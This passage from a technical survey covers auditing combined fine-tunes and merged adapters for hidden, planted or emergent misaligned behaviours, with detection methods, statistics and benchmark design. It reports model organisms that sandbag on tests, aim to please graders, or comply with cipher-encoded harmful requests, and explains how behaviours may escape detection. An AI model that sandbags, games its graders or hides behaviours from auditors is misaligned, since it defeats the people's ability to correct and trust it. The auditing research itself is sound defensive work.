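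*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares output logits instead. At each position in ordinary web text, the method lists the tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. It still outperformed the activity method when the training data contained up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one. In models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them.

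They also tried it on a model trained on false facts about two subjects, cakes and comments in computer code. Grouping tokens that rose in the same contexts largely separated the two subjects and exposed a third group of capitalised fragments, left over from headings in the training documents. This test comes closer than most to examining a model with several modifications. But the groups show what the model learned from each subject, and a behaviour that needs both might not form its own group.

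A crosscoder takes more compute. It learns a shared set of features for two models, and testers then look for features that only one of them uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this as a first step towards finding unexpected behaviours, but other tests are needed to confirm the results.

Testers can also take the weight delta apart. Singular value decomposition orders its rank-one pieces by size:

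$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

A tester can keep only the largest piece and question the resulting model, hoping that this piece contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training that conceals it. In exploratory trials on AuditBench models, this worked much better for behaviours learned from documents than for those learned from conversations. The approach has a basic limit for merges, because the merged delta is just the sum of the original deltas. The interaction lies in how the rest of the model responds to that sum, so the tester has to run the model to see it.

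### Training a model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of the copies, makes it describe its own learned behaviour. A tester can add this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same model and ask the model whether it does anything unusual.

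An agent using this adapter succeeded in 59 percent of AuditBench runs, about the same as with text completion. The adapter also helped expose a disguised attack in which nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, from training data that looked either harmless or unreadable. Its reports never mentioned the cipher, but for seven of the nine models they led at least once to the correct conclusion that the model complied with harmful requests.

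The adapter was less successful on the model organism with 52 grader biases. It named 16 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the underlying aim of pleasing the grader. It had been trained to name only one behaviour per model. It also reports behaviours that models don't have. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses about models that underperform on some tests on purpose, but also in 15.8 percent of responses about similar models that don't.

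A tester could add the introspection adapter to the starting model, to the model with each of the two modifications alone and to the combination, then look for reports that come only from the combination. This would also expose false reports that appear in all four models. However, the adapter is another modification, so it might change the interaction the tester wants to find. The tester therefore needs to check any reported behaviour in the combination without the adapter.

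### Comparing the combination with an additive prediction

None of these tools looks specifically for behaviour that the separate modifications don't predict. A tester with access to the output probabilities of all four models could look for it directly. Let $p_0$, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$ be their probabilities for the next token $u$ after a text $h$. If the two modifications' effects add in log-odds, the combination should follow

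$$p_{\text{pred}}(u \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)} \cdot \frac{p_A(u \mid h)\; p_B(u \mid h)}{p_0(u \mid h)},$$

where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The search would then work like this:

1. Collect several thousand varied prompts, including ones with cues from both modifications' training data.
2. Let the combination answer each prompt once.
3. Run all four models on each prompt and answer, recording their probabilities at every position.
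4. Find tokens whose actual probability is far above or below the prediction, ignoring tokens that are too rare under both to matter.
5. Read the prompts with the largest gaps, and sample more answers to them.

Here are two invented prompts, each with the probability of a token that would begin a harmful answer. For simplicity, all other tokens count as one alternative.

| Prompt | Neither | A only | B only | Predicted for both | Actual for both | Actual ÷ predicted |
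|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 10% | 55% | 55% | 1 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

The first prompt is more dangerous, but the additive prediction accounts for all of the danger. The second would usually look harmless in a few samples, but the token is 20 times as likely as predicted. The probe would therefore rank the second prompt near the top of the list and the first near the bottom, so testers also need ordinary testing of the combination to find the first.

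A further step could make the rare behaviour visible in the text. The tester would sample from a distribution that exaggerates the gap:

$$p_\alpha(u \mid h) \propto p_{AB}(u \mid h) \left(\frac{p_{AB}(u \mid h)}{p_{\text{pred}}(u \mid h)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the harmful token in the second prompt rises from 2 to 29 percent. Setting $\alpha$ too high would make the text incoherent.

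*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the same kind of exaggeration for a single fine-tune. The method reverses the changes that safety training made to a model's probabilities until a rare failure becomes common, measures its rate, and extrapolates back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 judged responses. It needs a precisely defined failure, such as comparing two passwords insecurely, so it can measure a behaviour that the probe has found but can't discover new ones.

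The additive probe has its own weaknesses. It would flag every kind of interaction, including many harmless changes of format or tone. It measures one token at a time, so it could miss a behaviour that the model can begin in many different ways, each only slightly more likely than predicted. It may also miss a behaviour that needs a cue absent from all the prompts.

The single-adapter models must also carry each adapter at the strength it has in the merge. Otherwise the tester may mistake the effect of weakening an adapter for an interaction. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) includes this control for a merge of two adapters, one trained on Portuguese oil-drilling reports and one trained to answer questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best merge did slightly better than the best question-answering model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the merge did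 worse than either adapter alone over much of the range of strengths, and weakening the adapters can't explain that loss.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full additive probe on two separate modifications of a language model. Researchers have tried related measurements, such as the disentanglement test that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran on image models, but that test also counts effects that merely add.

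The closest measurement on language models is in *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), which combines the early layers of a base model or its fine-tuned version with the late layers of either one, then computes the four-way contrast in logits. The contrast was positive in all five released model pairs tested (4 to 32 billion parameters), so the fine-tuned late layers had a larger effect when they followed their own early layers. This shows that testers can measure interactions in a language model's logits, but the two fine-tuned halves were trained together in the same fine-tune, not as separate modifications.

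### A benchmark of planted interactions

In AuditBench, the tests of limited-parameter fine-tuning and most tests of internal comparison, one modification was enough to produce the planted behaviour. A tool could do well on all of them and still miss behaviours that need two modifications, or flag every pair.

A benchmark could measure both kinds of error. Each entry would contain all four models, with several training runs of each to show how much the result varies. Some pairs would have a planted interaction and others would be decoys. The planted interactions should differ in how they arise:

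- documents that link two behaviours, followed by a fine-tune on one of them;
- two adapters trained so that one writes an internal feature and the other reads it;
- a behaviour that appears only when quantization follows a particular fine-tune;
- a behaviour that appears in one order of training and not the other;
- a chain that needs three modifications, with every pair harmless.

Interactions deliberately planted between modifications should include suppressed safeguards and reversals as well as new behaviours, and some should appear only when the prompt contains a cue. The people who plant them should mix unrelated data into the training sets, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. Even then, planted interactions may be easier to find than accidental ones.

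The decoys are just as important. In some, one adapter alone would cause the behaviour. In others, two small effects would add in log-odds until the behaviour became common, as in the refusal example. In a third group, the combined model would write worse but show no new behaviour. A tool that raised no alarms on 60 decoys would probably have a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.

Scoring should give separate credit for naming the behaviour, identifying which modifications cause it and finding a prompt that triggers it, and should record the resources used for each success. The benchmark should also test tools with different levels of access, since an outside auditor may have only the combined model, while a developer may also have the starting model and the two single-modification models. The hardest version would withhold the combined model and require tools to predict how it will behave.

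## How can a tester tell a real interaction from noise or a damaged model?

A search across many combinations will flag some pairs that don't interact. The contrast can be large by chance, an adapter can be faulty, or the combined model can be so damaged that a judge mistakes nonsense for bad intent. A tester therefore needs enough independent data, adapters that work, and controls for simpler explanations.

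### Sample size

The contrast combines four measured rates, so it carries the sampling error of all four. With $n$ independent responses per cell, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) + p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}{n}}.$$

Suppose a behaviour's true rate is 2 percent with neither modification, 5 percent with each alone and 15 percent with both. The interaction contrast is 15 − 5 − 5 + 2, or 7 points. With 100 responses in each of the four conditions, its standard error is 4.9 points, so a typical 95 percent interval would run from about −3 to 17. With 400 responses in each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but a test at the 5 percent level would still miss the interaction about one time in five.

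The same rates are close to additive in log-odds, where adding the separate effects predicts a rate of 12 percent for the combination. The standard error of the interaction contrast is $\sqrt{\sum 1/(n\,p(1-p))}$, summed over the four cells. With 400 responses per cell, the contrast is 0.26 with a standard error of 0.50, and detecting it reliably would take about 11,500 responses per cell. Half of the variance comes from the starting model, because its rate is the lowest. Large interactions can be detected with far fewer responses. For the invented pair of adapters that produced answers urging users to stop their medicine 64 percent of the time, the contrast is 3.3, nearly five standard errors at 400 responses per cell.

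These formulas assume roughly normal errors, which is a poor approximation when a cell contains only a few positive responses. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer and colleagues warn against relying on this approximation and also examine the case where questions come in related groups.

### Repeated questions and repeated training runs

Fifty answers to one question carry less information than one answer to each of fifty questions, because some questions invite the behaviour and others don't. Treating the fifty answers as independent is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes a correction from survey statistics. With $m$ answers per question, the variance grows by the factor

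$$1 + \rho\,(m-1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If $\rho$ is 0.2, then 400 responses made of 50 answers to each of eight questions are worth only 37 independent ones. Two answers to each of 200 questions are worth 333. With eight questions, no amount of sampling gets beyond the equivalent of 40.

A simple remedy is to compute the contrast separately for each question and take the standard error from the spread of those values. This also makes use of all four models having answered the same questions. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups to be reliable. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, instead resamples whole questions with all their answers.

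The coupling experiments by Hahm and colleagues used ten answers to each of ten questions. If $\rho$ were 0.3, each cell would carry about as much information as 27 independent responses, and their lowest combined rate, 23 percent, would have a standard error of about 8 points. The rate would still be clearly above zero, but a 7-point contrast would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Sampling more responses from one model doesn't show what another training run would have produced. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. A researcher who trained one of those three only once could have reported either result. In the work on invented-token documents, O'Brien and colleagues found that instruction-following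 improved by similar amounts across reinforcement learning runs, but misalignment varied so much that they warn against relying on its average. A tester should report each run as well as the mean.

Suppose the combined model's rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run, the contrast has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many responses the tester collects. With four runs this minimum falls to 2.5, but the tester must also estimate the variation from only those runs, which widens the confidence interval. An average contrast of 7 points would be significant with five runs but not with four. For a merge, each repeat should use a newly trained A, a newly trained B and their merge to calculate one new contrast.

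### Nine hundred tests

Testing 45 pairs for 20 behaviours requires 900 tests. If no pair interacts, about 45 tests will still be significant at the 5 percent level. *evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent across 900 tests, the strongest result must be about four standard errors from zero. Detecting the 7-point contrast would then take about 1,200 independent responses per cell.

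Scoring a single misalignment rate instead of 20 behaviours reduces the number of tests but can hide a real interaction. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours in 104 fine-tuned models and also asked each model the eight general questions common in this field. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Similarly, a combination of modifications could make a model more deceptive and less sycophantic than predicted while its overall misalignment rate matched the prediction.

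A better way to save responses is to search with one set of data and confirm with another. With a threshold of 1 percent, a search of 900 tests would produce about nine false alarms. The tester would then collect new responses for only the flagged cases, and correct for perhaps a dozen tests instead of 900. With 1,000 independent responses per cell, the 7-point contrast is 4.5 standard errors from zero and would easily pass the corrected threshold.

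The confirmation needs new questions as well as new answers, because results chosen for being large tend to shrink. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards as interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning had shifted three models towards misaligned answers. For discovery, the researchers used 50 pairs of answers selected from the outputs of one of the models. The average shift was 30 to 37 percent smaller on ten validation pairs.

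Testers also need to decide how they will analyse the results before they see them. When Zhou and Rodolà compared how quickly broad and narrow harm fade in a merge, they chose the range of practically useful mixtures before looking at the differences. The difference was significant in 11 of the 16 comparisons in that range and never reversed.

### Faulty adapters

Before interpreting a contrast, a tester should check that both adapters work on the model being tested. *Audit Before You Merge* added two faulty adapters to a merge of four sound ones for Llama 3.1. The original merge scored 61.5 percent on a mathematics test. Adding a nearly empty adapter changed the score to 61.2 percent, while adding one made for Llama 3 lowered it to 38.1 percent. Together, the two faulty adapters accounted for about 12 of the 21.7 points lost in the merge described earlier.

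The wrong-version adapter's page listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. A quick behavioural test would have missed the problem, because on ten short prompts the adapter changed the most likely next token twice, no more often than the sound adapters did. The nearly empty adapter never changed it. The experiment shows which adapter did the damage, but not whether the version mismatch was the cause. The adapter's delta was also almost three times as large as the largest delta among the sound adapters, which could explain the damage instead. Running the adapter on Llama 3 would distinguish between these explanations.

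Such mismatches are common in search results on public hubs. Only 18 of 200 adapters passed the audit when it was extended from the two base models in its main sample to five. Of four candidates for version 0.3 of a Mistral model, two had been made for version 0.1 or 0.2, and both were large enough to pass a check of size alone. A tester should also record a cryptographic hash of each adapter file and of the base model, because the owner of a public page can replace the files.

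Undamaged adapters can also give a misleading impression of interference. In the same study, the starting model scored 70.7 percent in mathematics. It scored 66.0 percent with the mathematics adapter alone, 65.4 with the general-language one, 72.3 with the medical one and 68.5 with the code one. Adding up those separate effects predicts 60.1 percent for the merge of all four. The measured score was 60.3 percent, or 61.5 in a later run with updated testing software. The separate effects can therefore explain the drop of about 10 points without any interaction. However, the prediction combines the errors of five measured scores. Even with 1,319 questions, the difference between the predicted and measured scores has a standard error of about 5 points if the scores are treated as independent.

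### Controls

Once the data and adapters are sound, a control can test whether some simpler cause would produce the same result:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated modification of equal size | Any change this large has the same effect | Zhou and Rodolà's adapter of random numbers |
| Same amount of other training | Longer training is enough, whatever the data | Schreiber and Goldstein's models trained on secure code |
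| Similar but different target behaviour | Any fine-tune of this kind brings out the behaviour | Hahm and colleagues' fine-tune on chemistry |
| Reversed order | The effect depends on which modification comes last | Kolbeinsson and colleagues' edits before and after pruning |
| Coherence check | The judge is reacting to broken text | Domingues and colleagues' separate coherence score |
| Other judge cutoffs | The result depends on where the line falls | Zhou and Rodolà's six pairs of cutoffs |
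| Second judge | The result reflects one judge's habits | Hahm and colleagues' two additional judges |

The tester needs the unrelated modification as a control because odd but harmless training can cause some misalignment by itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were then misaligned. After training on scatological answers, the figure was 4.5 percent. If a combination of A and B misbehaves in 5 percent of responses, the tester should replace B with an unrelated modification of the same size and compute the contrast again. Only the difference between the two contrasts is specific to B.

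The amount of training can change the result even when the data stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. If a tester trains the combination for longer than the single-modification models, the extra steps alone could produce a contrast.

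The best controls differ from the tested condition in just one respect. Domingues and colleagues trained a matching control for 12 of their 13 datasets, using the same prompts, settings and random seed but well-behaved answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the training prompts nor the test questions explain the effect. For inoculation prompting, the LessWrong post *inoculation prompting hides misalignment* describes four models, trained with the usual malicious prompt, no prompt, neutral facts such as Iceland having no mosquitoes, and 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt. The neutral facts test whether any prompt would have the same effect, and the paraphrases test whether the exact wording matters.

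*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that some reported misalignment and realignment may reflect surface features of the training data, and recommends controlling for response length. For a combination of modifications A and B, this means checking whether differences in length or format between their datasets could explain the result.

### Damaged text and unreliable judges

A badly damaged model can look misaligned because a judge may give nonsense a low alignment score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the field's usual safeguard, counting an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100 and its coherence score is at least 50.

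Dropping incoherent answers can create a different error by inflating a damaged model's misalignment rate. Suppose each single-modification model gives 100 coherent answers, 12 of them misaligned. The combined model also gives 12 misaligned answers out of 100, but 60 of its answers are nonsense. Its misalignment rate among coherent answers is 12 of 40, or 30 percent, compared with 12 percent for the others, even though it gave the same number of misaligned answers. The tester should report the misalignment rate among all answers, the rate among coherent answers, and the share of answers that were incoherent.

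Coherence fell in all eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, with the largest drop, 26.5 percentage points, in Qwen3-8B. They also flagged any model that became more misaligned while losing more than 5 points in general ability. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest increase in misalignment, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence.

The judge is another source of error. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Running one judge twice doesn't reveal this variation. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge gave identical scores 94 percent of the time when they reran it, but its agreement with a second judge was only moderate.

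Some judge errors cancel in the contrast. If a judge flags a share $t$ of the truly bad answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the measured rate is $f + (t-f)p$. When $t$ and $f$ are the same in all four cells, the measured contrast is

$$I_{\text{measured}} = (t-f)\,I.$$

A judge with constant error rates makes an interaction look smaller when it is measured in probabilities, but doesn't create one. It can still badly distort log-odds, because a false-alarm rate of 4 percent makes a true rate of 0.1 percent look like 4.1 percent. If the error rates vary, the judge can also create a false interaction. For example, if the combined model writes in a strange style that raises the false-alarm rate from 4 to 10 percent, a contrast of about 6 percentage points can appear without any real interaction. The tester can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from every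 cell, not just from the combination.

### Showing that two modifications do not interact

Suppose all four true rates are about 5 percent, each cell has 100 responses and the measured contrast is 1 point. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the result is not significant, but an interaction of 8 points is still plausible.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest interaction that would be acceptable, and concludes that the contrast is within it only if

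$$I - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -\delta \quad\text{and}\quad I + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta.$$

The 90 percent confidence interval must fit inside the margin. In this example, with a 5-point margin, the tester would need about 650 independent responses per cell to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true contrast is zero.

The margin has to suit the behaviour. A 5-point margin would allow a serious harm to rise from 0.1 to 4 percent, making it 40 times as common. A margin can also be wide compared with the effect under study, as it was in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. If the score measures harm and only increases matter, the tester can drop the lower limit.

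A tester can claim that all 900 contrasts are within the margin only if all 900 tests pass. Because one failure rules out the claim, the tester does not need to correct for false alarms, but a single unlucky sample can rule out a true claim. If the tests were independent and every true contrast were zero, the tester would need about 2,100 responses per cell for an 80 percent chance of passing them all. The claim would still cover only the behaviours and prompts tested.

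### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Much of the evidence about hidden and combined behaviours comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. Researchers know which behaviours they planted, so they can count how often a method misses them. They can't do this for accidental behaviours, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. But planting a behaviour may leave marks that natural behaviours lack, or may damage the model in ways that ordinary training would not.

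Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used two small models to train 61 organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. The methods included training on example conversations, training on documents, and preference training. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity.

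Success at detecting quirks varied widely between model organisms that behaved almost identically. The most realistic method of creating an organism added the quirk to the data for the model's original preference training, which often made it harder to detect than a quirk added afterwards. Quirks were harder still to detect when they were copied into a different model by training it on an organism's answers. Good results on ordinary organisms may therefore overstate how well a tool would find a behaviour that arose naturally.

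But planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. On average, they kept 86 percent of the original model's chat-quality score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them by direct preference optimisation largely repaired this damage. One auditing tool, which translates internal activity into likely words, was better at recovering the rules of organisms that regained more general ability. It also did better on the less damaged organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. These are correlations, but they suggest that auditing tools sometimes fail because the organism is damaged.

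Neither study planted an interaction, and most of the organisms had only one or two billion parameters. The results are still relevant to a benchmark of planted interactions, because damage to an organism could produce a contrast by itself. The benchmark's designers should plant each interaction by several methods, check every cell for ordinary competence and report the results for each method separately.

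Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend merging an organism back towards its starting model, but this weakens interactions more than separate effects. For an adapter, merging means multiplying its strength by a factor $q$ below 1. At $q = 0.7$, an organism would keep about 70 percent of each separate effect but only 49 percent of the interaction. They also advise against routinely mixing in ordinary chat data, which damaged some organisms. Mixing in unrelated data is the usual way to weaken the traces that narrow training leaves, so a benchmark designer may have to accept either clearer traces or more damage, and should measure both.

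A planted pair can show that a kind of interaction is possible and whether a tool can detect that example, but not how often interactions arise by accident.
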